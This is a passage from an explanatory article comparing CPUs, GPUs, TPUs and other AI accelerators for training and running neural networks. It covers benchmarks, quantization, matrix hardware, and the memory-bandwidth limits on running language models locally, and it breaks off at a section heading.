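Part of the difference comes from the choice of chips, since some studies compared a fast GPU with a laptop processor. Many also compared tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code. Lee and colleagues tuned the CPU program for fluid flow by spreading it over all the cores, using SIMD instructions and rearranging the data in memory. Both chips then ran about as fast as their memory allowed, and the GPU's advantage fell to a factor of 5, close to the 4.4-fold difference in memory bandwidth.

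Using all four cores made most of the CPU programs 3 to 4 times as fast. Cutting the data into blocks that fit in the cache made sorting and searching 3 to 5 times as fast, and such gains multiply when combined. A program that uses one core and no SIMD instructions cannot exceed 6.4 GFLOP/s on the i7-960, so the GPU's 364 GFLOP/s in matrix multiplication would look like a speedup of at least 57 times. If the program also used the cache badly, the apparent speedup could easily pass 100 times.

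Raina and colleagues reported a 72.6-fold speedup for their largest layer, which needs similar caution even though they used a tuned library on the CPU. Their dual-core processor had a theoretical peak of about 50 GFLOP/s (2 cores × 4 lanes × 2 operations × 3.16 GHz), and the GTX 280's peak was only about 18 times as high. The remaining factor of four roughly matches the unexplained slowdown of their CPU on the largest layers.

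The ratio also varied widely between calculations. The GPU was about 15 times as fast at detecting collisions between solid objects, because it could use its texture circuits to look up intermediate results. The CPU was faster at sorting, and about twice as fast at a physics calculation in which all the threads had to wait for one another after each small batch of work. When multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector, the CPU could keep the vector in its cache, while the GPU had to fetch it from main memory, which cancelled much of the GPU's advantage in bandwidth.

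### The objection that Intel chose an old GPU

Intel sold CPUs, and its own GPU project was running late, so critics soon looked for bias. Bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010) pointed out that the GTX 280 dated from June 2008 and the i7-960 from October 2009. In *Intel*, De Maesschalck (2010) quotes a reply from Andy Keane, who ran Nvidia's GPU computing business. Keane complained that Intel had tested Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs, and he believed it had run the GPU programs without optimising them. He also said hundreds of developers had seen speedups of 100 times or more.

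In *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, the blogger mrb estimated how a newer card, AMD's HD 5870, would have performed. Its peak speed was 2,720 GFLOP/s, 4.37 times the 622 GFLOP/s that mrb considered the right figure for the GTX 280, counting one multiplication and one addition per unit per cycle. Multiplying Intel's figure of 2.5 for the GTX 280's advantage over the CPU by 4.37 gives almost 11 times for the HD 5870. The card cost $390 and the CPU $570, so the advantage per dollar would be 16 times.

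The age of the card is a fair objection, since a newer one would have widened the gap. But mrb's estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every program speeds up in proportion to peak arithmetic speed, and several of the fourteen were limited by memory or by delays from other threads. The dispute over peak figures doesn't affect the 2.5 figure, which Lee and colleagues calculated from measured speeds.

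Keane's suspicion that the GPU code was unoptimised looks weak. Lee and colleagues ran Nvidia's own libraries on the GPU for matrix multiplication and Fourier transforms. They also left out the time taken to copy data to the card, which favoured the GPU.

The point about price matters more for somebody buying new hardware than for somebody who wants to use an existing computer, which already has a CPU and may have no suitable graphics card.

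Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues at Georgia Tech reached a similar result with three scientific calculations. In *On the limits of GPU acceleration* (2010), they put equal effort into tuning the CPU and GPU versions and found that two quad-core CPUs roughly matched one or two GPUs. Feldman, in *GPU Computing II* (2010), added that a high-end GPU drew nearly as much power as two such CPUs, so the GPU had little advantage per watt. He also noted that Intel helped fund the study. All three calculations access memory less regularly than a neural network does, so they suit GPUs less well.

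Both sides also argued about the programmer's effort. Keane suggested that getting good speed from a multicore CPU takes a team of experts, while HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* objected that Intel had never called parallel programming easy. The effort matters less for neural networks than for most software, because experts can tune a matrix library once and everyone who trains or runs a network can then use it.

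The average ratio of 2.5 is of limited use for judging neural networks, which consist mostly of matrix products. The relevant ratios are 3.9 for large matrix products and about 5 for calculations limited by memory bandwidth. The i7-960 would have done worse against a newer card, but these measurements don't support a factor of 100.

### Dividing the learning between cores

Lee and colleagues needed all of the CPU's cores to get these results. For machine learning, Chu, Kim and colleagues, in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, had described a general way of using them in 2006. Many learning algorithms use their training data only to compute sums over the examples. To fit a linear formula y = θᵀx by least squares, for instance, a program computes

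A = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and b = Σ xᵢyᵢ

and then solves Aθ = b. Each core can add up the terms for its own share of the examples, and one core then combines the partial sums. Apart from rounding, the answer is the same as on a single core. In a neural network, the gradient over a set of examples is also a sum, so each core can send its own examples forward and backward through the network.

Chu and colleagues wrote ten common algorithms in this form. On a PC with two 700 MHz Pentium III processors, the neural network ran 1.9 times as fast on average as on one. On a simulated multicore chip, it ran 15.5 times as fast with 16 cores, 29 times with 32 and 54 times with 64. These figures fit Amdahl's law if about 0.3% of the work cannot be divided.

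If a program updates the weights after every example, the cores have to take turns changing the same numbers. Chu and colleagues avoided this by going through all the examples before each update, but a network trained this way may need many more passes over the data. A pass that is 54 times as fast therefore does not make the whole training 54 times as fast as the best single-core method. The data for the simulated test also had only eight inputs per example, so the cores had few gradients to combine. Lin, of National Taiwan University, cites the work in lecture slides while warning that an algorithm may fit a parallel framework and still be hard to implement efficiently.

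Later programs mostly compromise by dividing a batch of some hundreds or thousands of examples between processors and updating the weights after each batch.

### Speech recognition in real time

In 2011, Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao at Google tested how fast a CPU could run a trained neural network, in *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*. GPUs were still rare in large computing clusters because of their cost, reliability and the difficulty of programming them. Google wanted to recognise speech from mobile phones, and a recogniser has to keep up with the person speaking.

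The network received 11 overlapping snippets of sound, each described by 40 numbers, and estimated which of 7,969 speech states the speaker was in. Between input and output it had layers of 2,000 units, for a total of about 29 million weights. It had to run 100 times for each second of speech, which takes about 5.8 billion operations. Vanhoucke and colleagues measured the computing time on an Intel Xeon processor after each improvement:

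| Version of the program | Time per second of speech |
|---|---|
| Simple 32-bit code | 3.89 s |
| Hand-tuned loops | 3.09 s |
| 32-bit SIMD instructions | 1.36 s |
| 8-bit numbers without suitable SIMD instructions | 1.52 s |
| 8-bit numbers with SSSE3 instructions | 0.51 s |
| The same with SSE4 instructions | 0.47 s |
| The same in batches | 0.36 s |

The hand-tuned version computed eight products per turn of the loop, so it checked for the end of the loop less often. It also kept four running sums, so one addition didn't have to wait for the one before it. SIMD instructions then handled four 32-bit numbers at a time. Vanhoucke and colleagues wrote these instructions by hand because, in their experience, compilers that inserted them automatically produced much slower code.

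The next step was quantization. The outputs of the middle layers lie between 0 and 1, so 8-bit integers can represent them fairly well. In every layer except the first, the program scaled the weights to fit between −128 and 127 and rounded them. This shrank the network to between a third and a quarter of its former size, but at first it ran more slowly than the 32-bit SIMD version.

The gain came from an instruction in Intel's SSSE3 set that happened to suit the calculation. It multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds neighbouring products, giving eight 16-bit sums. A sum too large for 16 bits becomes the largest number that fits, which does little harm because the function f flattens large values. This instruction cut the time from 1.52 to 0.51 seconds, and using SSE4 to convert the sums to 32 bits faster cut it to 0.47.

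Quantizing the recogniser from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers made it faster without making it less accurate. On 27,400 spoken queries and messages, the complete system got 14.9% of words wrong with 32-bit numbers and 14.8% with 8-bit numbers. With 32-bit numbers, the slowest tenth of recordings took at least 2.91 times as long to process as to speak. With 8-bit numbers, this figure fell to 0.90, so the system processed about nine in ten recordings faster than real time.

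Vanhoucke and colleagues also ran the network on an Nvidia Tesla C2070, a GPU for scientific computing, using 32-bit numbers. Its speed depended almost entirely on how many snippets it could process together:

| Batch size | CPU, 8-bit | GPU, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 s | 0.49 s |
| 2 | 0.41 s | 0.25 s |
| 4 | 0.37 s | 0.13 s |
| 8 | 0.36 s | 0.07 s |
| 128 | not measured | 0.02 s |

The CPU and GPU were equally fast when processing one snippet at a time. Doubling the batch size roughly halved the GPU's time per snippet, because most of its arithmetic units had been idle, but helped the CPU much less. The GPU was more than five times as fast at a batch size of 8, and at 128 it reached 18 times the CPU's best speed. The comparison somewhat favours the CPU, because only the CPU used 8-bit numbers, which would probably have sped up the GPU too. When both used 32-bit numbers, the GPU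 was 2.8 times as fast even with one snippet at a time.

CPUs are therefore most competitive when batches are small. A live recogniser can collect a few snippets before it answers, but collecting a batch of 128 would take more than a second. Someone transcribing an archive has no such limit and would do much better with the GPU.

The last layer contained 55% of the weights, but the recogniser needed only about 30% of that layer's outputs at any moment. Vanhoucke and colleagues computed only those outputs, in batches where possible, which further reduced the time on the CPU to about 0.21 seconds.

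### SLIDE and the networks that skip most of their work

In *SLIDE*, Chen, Medini and colleagues (2019) at Rice University and Intel took the idea of computing only the necessary outputs much further, and claimed that a CPU could then beat a GPU even at training. They trained a network that took a description of one Amazon product and predicted which others a buyer might also want. It had one hidden layer of only 128 units but 670,091 outputs, one per product, so more than 99% of the computation was in the output layer. A buyer would want few of these products, so nearly all of the outputs were close to zero.

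SLIDE uses hash functions to find the outputs worth computing. A hash function turns a list of numbers into a short code, and the ones SLIDE uses tend to give similar lists the same code. Before training, the program computes codes from each output unit's weights and files the units in tables under those codes. For each example, it hashes the hidden layer's output, looks up the units filed under the same codes, and computes only those. It treats the others as zero and updates only the weights it has used. It refiles the units from time to time because their weights change during training.

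On the Amazon data, SLIDE computed about 3,000 output units per example, fewer than 0.5% of the total. Two examples rarely use the same units, so each core can process its own example and update the shared weights without waiting for the others. A server with 44 CPU cores trained the network in about 1 hour. TensorFlow, Google's standard machine-learning software, took 3.5 hours on an Nvidia V100, a leading data-center GPU of the time, because it computed every output. SLIDE needed about as many training steps as TensorFlow to reach a given accuracy, even though it skipped most of the units.

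Daghaghi, Meisburger and colleagues (2021), in *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs*, improved the program for newer Intel processors and reported training up to 15.5 times as fast as on the V100. Most of the improvement over the first version came from storing data and weights next to one another, which made better use of the caches. Wider SIMD instructions alone made training at most about 1.2 times as fast.

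The later experiments also show how much the original claim depended on the experimental settings. Chen and colleagues trained on batches of up to 256 examples. Daghaghi and colleagues found that batches of 1,024 made the network more accurate, raising the share of its top recommendations that were correct from about 32% to more than 35%. With these larger batches, the original SLIDE on a 48-core server was 1.26 times slower than the V100, and on a 112-core server it was only 1.1 times faster.

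Neither paper separates the effect of the CPU from that of the algorithm. On the 112-core server, the improved SLIDE trained the Amazon network 7.8 times as fast as TensorFlow on the V100. It was also 7.9 times as fast as TensorFlow on the same server, so TensorFlow ran at nearly the same speed on both machines. SLIDE's advantage therefore came entirely from the new algorithm and its programming. Daghaghi and colleagues said they had not investigated whether the algorithm could run on a GPU, where it might have been faster or slower.

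TensorFlow ran no faster on a V100 than on a server with four large CPUs, which also suggests that the task was unusual. The input lists were almost entirely zeros and the network had a single enormous layer, which leaves a GPU with few of the large, regular matrix products it does best. Most language and image models spread their arithmetic over many layers and would benefit less from hashing the last one. SLIDE shows that a better algorithm can make an existing CPU several times more useful on a suitable task, but it doesn't show that CPUs are better hardware for training in general.

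### CPU fleets and supercomputers

Large internet companies also used CPUs because they already owned a great many. *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) reports that Facebook ran most of its inference on CPUs and used both CPUs and GPUs for training. The company had enough servers for the busiest hours of the day, so many had spare capacity when fewer people were online. It used some of that capacity to train models across many machines. This was possible because one company controlled all the servers and the fast network between them.

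Fugaku-LLM, a language model that a group of Japanese universities, research institutes and companies released in 2024, shows that CPUs can train a fairly large modern model. The group trained the 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 380 billion tokens, using 13,824 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer. Each node has one processor, Fujitsu's A64FX, and no GPU. Fujitsu designed the chip for scientific computing, with 48 cores, wide SIMD units and very fast memory in the same package, so it is far from an ordinary office CPU. The group had to adapt training software written for GPUs and speed up its matrix routines.

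The part of Fugaku that trained the model had 13,824 A64FX processors, each with a peak of about 6.8 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, for a combined peak of about 93,000 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a data-center GPU from 2022, has a peak of about 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, so about 95 H100s would match that peak. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass), or 3 × 10²² in total. At peak speed, either set of processors would take a little under four days, and in practice considerably longer.

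### Server CPUs today, and the work beside the model

For inference on one request at a time, memory bandwidth is still the main limit, and the gap in bandwidth between CPUs and GPUs is smaller. Intel's fastest Xeon 6 server processors, from 2024, can read about 845 GB per second with the fastest memory they support. The H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second, and Nvidia's later B200 about 8,000. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored in one byte each, this limits a single user to about 105 tokens per second on the Xeon, 420 on the H100 and 1,000 on the B200. These limits are calculated from specifications, and measured speeds will be lower.

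The B200 has more than 9 times the bandwidth of the Xeon, but the H100 has 4 times, which is close to the GTX 280's lead over the i7-960. A server CPU can therefore run a small model fast enough for one reader. The GPU's advantage grows with large batches, although recent server CPUs have their own matrix instructions.

AI agents have given CPUs work other than running the language model. An agent is a program in which a language model takes a series of steps towards a goal, for example by searching the web, querying a database, or writing and testing code. The language model usually runs on a GPU, but the search software, the database and the code being tested run mostly on CPUs. These programs branch often and access memory irregularly, which suits a CPU core far better than a GPU.

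An agent's tools can take longer to run than the model itself. Raj, Wang and Krishna (2025), in *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*, measured several agent systems and found that tools running on the CPU took up to about 90% of the total time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast GPU could make a task at that upper limit only about 1.1 times as fast. The CPU's share will be much lower for agents that mostly generate text, and it changes with the speed of the model. Ordinary servers can run tools and tests without holding any of the model's weights, so a machine too slow or small for a large model can still do this part of an agent's work.

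## How far have chips been redesigned for AI?

Researchers first ran neural networks on chips designed for games, office software or science. Steinkraus and colleagues argued for this in 2005 on the grounds that special hardware for machine learning was expensive and soon went out of date. Their argument became much weaker once a single company had enough neural-network computation to keep special chips in use.

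### Google's Tensor Processing Unit

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how Google came to design its own AI chip. Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran at almost no cost on spare capacity in the company's data centers. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centers to run the speech-recognition networks. The company bought GPUs for training and designed its own chip for inference, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which was in service 15 months later.

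The main part of the TPU is a matrix unit, a grid of 256 × 256 cells. Each cell can multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the product to a running sum in every clock cycle. At 700 MHz, the peak speed is

256 × 256 cells × 2 operations × 0.7 GHz ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

If each of the 65,536 cells had to fetch its own two numbers, the chip would need to read 131,072 numbers per cycle, and the reading would take far more energy than the arithmetic. The TPU reads only 256 per cycle. Before the multiplication starts, each cell receives one weight and keeps it. The inputs then enter the grid from the left. Each cell multiplies the arriving input by its weight, adds the product to the partial sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum down and the input to the right. Each input therefore takes part in 256 multiplications after a single read, and each cell uses the same weight for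 the whole batch. Engineers call such a grid systolic because data moves through it in regular pulses.

The TPU lacks most of the circuits that help a CPU core run irregular programs. It has no caches and does not predict branches, and its control circuits take up 2% of the chip.

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six networks that represented 95% of the neural-network inference in Google's data centers. Its average speed, weighted by how much each network was used, was 29 times that of an 18-core Intel server CPU and 15 times that of one of the two GPUs on Nvidia's K80 card. On individual networks, it was 1.2 to 71 times as fast as the CPU. A server with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as one with CPUs alone.

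These figures come from the chip's designers, and part of the TPU's lead over the GPU came from response deadlines. One network had to return results within 7 milliseconds, which limited the GPU to batches of 16 inputs, while the TPU could use batches of 200. The TPU processed 225,000 inputs per second, 16.7 times as many as the GPU. With larger batches and no deadline, it processed 7.7 times as many. The K80 also had no fast instructions for 8-bit numbers, and Google ran it below its maximum clock speed to limit power and cooling.

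The TPU spent much of its time waiting for memory, which supplied only 34 GB per second. It would have needed about 1,350 inputs per batch to keep all its cells busy. With 200 inputs per batch, its roofline limit was 200/1,350 of its peak, or 13.6 trillion operations per second. Jouppi and colleagues measured 12.3 trillion. They estimated that the faster kind of memory used on the K80 would have made the TPU two to three times as fast.

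A larger matrix unit, however, would have made the first TPU slightly slower. One network used matrices of 600 × 600 weights, which the 256 × 256 grid covers in nine steps. A 512 × 512 grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, and much of the grid is unused. Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, had floating-point arithmetic and faster memory, so it could also train networks.

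### Why shorter numbers help

Short numbers need much smaller multipliers. As in long multiplication on paper, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so the circuit's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision and a 16-bit one has 11, which suggests that the multiplier should shrink by a factor of (24/11)² ≈ 4.8. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, lists circuit areas for an older manufacturing process that give a factor of 4.7. The table shows his figures, with energy in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The last column is the memory that a model with 8 billion parameters needs.

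| Format | Multiplier area | Energy per multiplication | Memory for 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 7,700 µm² | 3.7 pJ | 32 GB |
| 16-bit floating point | 1,640 µm² | 1.1 pJ | 16 GB |
| 8-bit integer | 282 µm² | 0.2 pJ | 8 GB |

Reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, according to the same list, about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Storing numbers in half as many bits also halves the energy needed to read each one, and doubles the maximum speed of inference for a single user.

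With 4 bits per weight, the 8-billion-parameter model shrinks to 4 GB. The usual 4-bit floating-point format, FP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Programs therefore divide the weights into small groups and store a scaling factor for each group. If 16 weights share an 8-bit factor, each weight takes 4.5 bits on average.

Training needs more precision, as Steinkraus and colleagues found with their ATI card. Training programs usually multiply in a short format but add the products in 32 bits, and they keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates.

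### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its V100 data-center GPU in 2017. They save energy on instructions as well as on reading numbers. Dally estimated that fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. The arithmetic in a single 16-bit multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules. A tensor-core instruction has the same overhead but multiplies small blocks of numbers, which takes 110 picojoules, so the overhead is spread over much more arithmetic.

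According to Dally, the inference speed of a single Nvidia chip rose about a thousandfold in ten years:

| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Arithmetic counted |
|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.9 | 32-bit |
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 16-bit |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16-bit, tensor cores |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | 8-bit, tensor cores, skipping zeros |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | 8-bit, tensor cores, skipping zeros |

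He attributed a factor of about 16 to shorter number formats and 12.5 to instructions that do more work at once, such as those for the tensor cores. Another factor of 2 came from sparsity: if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the newer chips can skip them. Better manufacturing, which made transistors smaller, contributed a factor of only about 2.5. The four factors multiply to 1,000, so by this account adapting the chips to AI contributed a factor of 400.

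This is a vendor's account, and it probably understates how much manufacturing contributed. The tensor cores had to fit on the chip, and the H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with about 7 billion on the K20X. The H100 also draws 700 watts, roughly three times as much as the K20X, so the gain per watt is closer to 340-fold. A program gets the full 1,000-fold gain only if it can use 8-bit numbers and its weights have the right pattern of zeros.

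Programs that still do ordinary 32-bit arithmetic have gained much less. Nvidia's newest data-center GPU, Rubin, reaches 130 TFLOP/s in that arithmetic, about 33 times as much as the K20X. It reaches about 4,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit matrix arithmetic. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), a summary of a talk by Dally, gives a newer figure, a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, again mostly from sources other than manufacturing. Part of that gain came from putting several pieces of silicon in one package.

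### Matrix instructions in CPUs

Intel and AMD adapted their CPUs in smaller steps. SSE gave each core four lanes for 32-bit numbers, AVX raised that to eight in 2011, and AVX-512 later raised it to sixteen. In 2019 Intel added instructions for the dot products in neural networks. One of them multiplies 64 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds each group of four products to one of sixteen 32-bit totals. The speech recogniser of Vanhoucke and colleagues had needed several instructions to do this.

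Intel introduced Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) with its Sapphire Rapids server processors in 2023. Intel describes AMX as a dedicated block of hardware on each core. Each block can do 1,024 operations on 16-bit numbers per cycle, so a processor with 64 such cores running at 2 GHz would have a peak of 131 TFLOP/s, slightly more than the V100. According to xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026), AMX takes up 12% of the combined area of a core and its own caches. Intel has offered it only in server processors.

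By October 2025, a joint group of AMD and Intel had agreed on a common matrix extension called ACE for x86, the instruction set that both companies' processors use (AMD, 2025). ACE builds on the existing SIMD registers. Each of two registers holds a 16 × 4 block of 8-bit numbers, and an ACE instruction combines every row of one block with every row of the other. This gives 16 × 16 results with four multiplications each, or 1,024 multiplications in total. An ordinary dot-product instruction does 64 multiplications on the same 128 numbers.

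In practice the gain will be much smaller than 16-fold. Programs have to move the results out one row at a time, and a chipmaker may reuse the existing multipliers and spread each instruction over several cycles. xpu.pub expects ACE to increase a core's area by about 3% and to speed up AI models only modestly. ACE is the first CPU extension to define instructions for FP4.

AMD and Intel agreed on ACE before either had built it. According to HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions*, it will probably appear first in AMD's Zen 7 processors, possibly including those for laptops, and the date for Intel's is unclear. The x86 laptops and desktops that people already own therefore generally have SIMD instructions but no matrix unit in their CPU cores.

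### Phones, laptops and neural processors

Arm designs the CPU cores in most phones. In September 2025 it introduced a set of designs called Lumex, whose CPU cores can use a matrix extension called SME2. Arm's *Accelerating Development Cycles and Scalable, High-Performance On-Device AI* claims that AI programs run up to five times as fast on Lumex as on the previous generation. Several cores share one matrix unit. xpu.pub considers this a better design than ACE, because usually only a few threads need the unit at once, and those threads benefit from a powerful one.

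Arm expects more than 3 billion devices to have SME or SME2 by 2030, with a combined speed of over 10 billion trillion operations per second. That averages about 3.3 trillion per device, less than many phones and laptops get from a separate neural processor.

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a circuit for neural-network inference that sits beside the CPU and GPU, usually on the same chip. Like the first TPU, it has a large unit for matrix arithmetic on low-precision numbers and does little else. Apple put one in its phones in 2017, mainly for tasks such as recognising faces. In 2024 Microsoft required laptops sold as "Copilot+ PCs" to have an NPU that could perform at least 40 trillion operations per second.

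A language model serving one user can't use most of that speed, because NPUs generally share main memory with the CPU. If a laptop's memory delivers 120 GB per second and the model has 8 billion 4-bit weights (4 GB), the limit is 30 tokens per second, whichever processor does the arithmetic. At that rate the model needs 2 × 8 billion × 30 = 480 billion operations per second, 1.2% of what the NPU can do. The NPU can still process long prompts faster and save battery power. In May 2026, xpu.pub judged that the "AI PC" had flopped so far because no Windows program had given people a strong reason to buy one.

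### A gaming card and a data-center chip

The RTX 5090 is Nvidia's top gaming card, and Rubin is its newest data-center GPU. In the table, the RTX 5090's specifications come from *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Full Specs*, and its launch price comes from The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX "Blackwell" GPUs*. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia and Wccftech.

| | RTX 5090 | Rubin | Ratio |
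|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic | 105 TFLOP/s | 130 TFLOP/s | 1.2 |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (RTX 5090: 32-bit sums) | 210 TFLOP/s | 4,000 TFLOP/s | 19 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 288 GB | 9 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.79 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 12 |
| Link to other GPUs, both directions | about 0.13 TB/s (PCIe 5.0) | 3.6 TB/s (NVLink) | 28 |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | no public list price | |

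Nineteen gaming cards bought at their launch price would have matched one Rubin's 16-bit matrix speed for about $38,000. They would have twice the Rubin's memory, but they would draw up to 11 kilowatts and exchange data far more slowly. The interconnect shows the widest gap in the table, so the gaming card compares best on jobs that fit on a single card.

Some of the differences are physical. Rubin consists of two large pieces of silicon with stacks of memory beside them in the same package, which allows very many short connections to the memory. The RTX 5090 has one piece of silicon, with memory chips around it on the circuit board, and software can't give it Rubin's bandwidth. The RTX 5090 is also slow at the 64-bit arithmetic that much scientific software needs. Nvidia chose to build only two 64-bit units into each multiprocessor, and this can't be changed once the chip is made. According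 to Nvidia's white paper, two units are just enough for programs that use 64-bit arithmetic to run correctly, and they do that arithmetic at 1/64 of the 32-bit rate.

Other limits are product decisions, since the chip itself could do more. The RTX 5090's tensor cores reach 419 TFLOP/s when they add up 16-bit products in 16 bits, but only half that when they add them up in 32 bits, as training usually requires. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with the same type of chip, does not slow down for 32-bit sums, and it has 96 GB of memory. The gaming card also uses only 170 of the chip's 192 multiprocessors and 96 of its 128 MB of second-level cache. This may be partly because chipmakers often sell large chips that have defects with the faulty parts switched off.

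The links between Nvidia's gaming cards have become worse for AI. The GTX 580 cards that trained AlexNet could read each other's memory directly. The RTX 3090 of 2020 had a connector for NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, but the RTX 4090 and 5090 have none. Nvidia's driver for the 4090 also blocked direct transfers over the ordinary PCIe connection. In 2024 a small company, tiny corp, got these transfers working by modifying the driver, so the hardware could already do them.

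### What remains of the graphics chip

The basic design of both chips comes from graphics. They run threads in warps on multiprocessors with shared buffers, much as Nvidia's chips did in 2006, and programmers still use CUDA. The high memory bandwidth was also first needed for games.

The RTX 5090 also keeps the hardware for drawing pictures, including 680 texture units, 170 units for tracing rays of light and the circuits that turn triangles into pixels. Running a language model uses none of this hardware, and data-center GPUs have lost most of it. The H100, for example, could run graphics programs on only two of its 66 pairs of multiprocessors.

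Chipmakers added tensor cores, short number formats and the skipping of zeros for AI, and expanded the memory and links of data-center chips to suit it. On the RTX 5090, the tensor cores do 16-bit matrix arithmetic with 32-bit sums only twice as fast as the ordinary units do 32-bit arithmetic. On Rubin the factor is about 31, so a data-center GPU is now mostly a matrix processor that organises threads the way a graphics chip does. Gaming cards also have tensor cores because games use them. Nvidia's DLSS software generates many of the pixels on the screen with neural networks, which takes less work than computing them all in the usual way.

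Some newer chips don't use the graphics design at all. Hashrate Index lists an inference chip called the Groq 3 LPU as part of the Rubin platform. The chip has about 500 MB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of about 80 TB per second, nearly four times Rubin's. A model with 8 GB of weights would need at least 16 of these chips, but each could read its share in about 6 microseconds.

### The hardware lottery

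All these chips are best at multiplying large, full matrices. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that hardware strengths like this have often decided which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. In her view, neural networks lost the lottery for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but researchers could not show their value until GPUs, which were made for games, turned out to suit them.

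Hooker expects specialised chips to make the problem worse. When she wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers designed for models that already had customers. Her main example is the capsule network, a type of image-recognition model. Barham and Isard found in 2019 that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. A researcher with such an idea has to accept slow experiments or wait for different hardware.

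Early work on graphics cards gives her argument some support. Steinkraus and colleagues rejected several other kinds of machine learning because they needed too many memory accesses, and Coates and colleagues restructured their network to give their GPUs full matrices to multiply. More recently, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips optimised for transformers, the networks behind most language models, could hold back alternatives such as models that generate text by diffusion.

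Hooker's explanation of why neural networks lost is less convincing. She describes CPUs as very badly suited to matrix multiplication, but Lee and colleagues multiplied matrices at 92% of a CPU's peak speed. GPUs mostly offered more arithmetic and bandwidth for the money. Hooker also acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so we can't say whether capsule networks would have won on chips designed for them.

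*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that the influence runs in both directions, because researchers can also shape hardware by writing software for features that are not yet common, which creates a market for them. Google built the TPU because its speech networks already worked. In 2020 Hooker herself expected chips to catch up with methods such as removing unneeded weights, and Nvidia's chips have partly done so. But these methods improve ordinary neural networks, which already had a large market, so the objection is weaker for an idea that has no customers yet.

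Dally's energy figures support a more basic objection, that neural networks owe their success less to luck than Hooker suggests. If reading a number from main memory takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it, any fast and efficient chip has to reuse each number many times. Methods made of large matrix products, which allow this reuse, would then have an advantage on almost any hardware buildable with current technology, even if no one had ever made a graphics card. Hardware may still have decided between different kinds of network.

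A future AI method that did not consist mainly of matrix products would get little from tensor cores. It would have to run on the ordinary arithmetic units, where Rubin, the newest data-center chip, is only about 1.2 times as fast as the RTX 5090, a gaming card. Rubin would still have twelve times the memory bandwidth, but a method limited by arithmetic would run almost as fast on the gaming card.

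## Can existing consumer and retired machines run today's models?

For a single user, a language model's speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and fast matrix arithmetic adds little. A computer that could never train a large model can therefore often run one, if it has enough memory to hold the model.

### One read of the weights for every token

Since the machine reads the weights from main memory again for every token, the speed for a single user has this limit:

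tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights takes 4 GB. A graphics card that reads 1,000 GB per second can generate at most 250 tokens per second with it, and a desktop CPU whose memory delivers 80 GB per second can generate at most 20. Most people read about four words per second, so even the CPU is fast enough for a conversation. With 16-bit weights, the CPU's limit would be 5 tokens per second.

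Measured speeds are lower than the limit set by memory bandwidth, but small models on a single card can come fairly close. Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, ran 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 288 GB per second of memory bandwidth. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, generated more than 325 tokens per second. Its usual 4-bit version takes up about 0.64 GB, so the limit is about 450 tokens per second.

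To generate each new token, the machine has to read the KV cache as well as the weights. This cache holds a set of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token of the conversation. As the conversation gets longer, the cache grows, taking up memory that could otherwise hold weights and slowing generation.

### What fits on one graphics card

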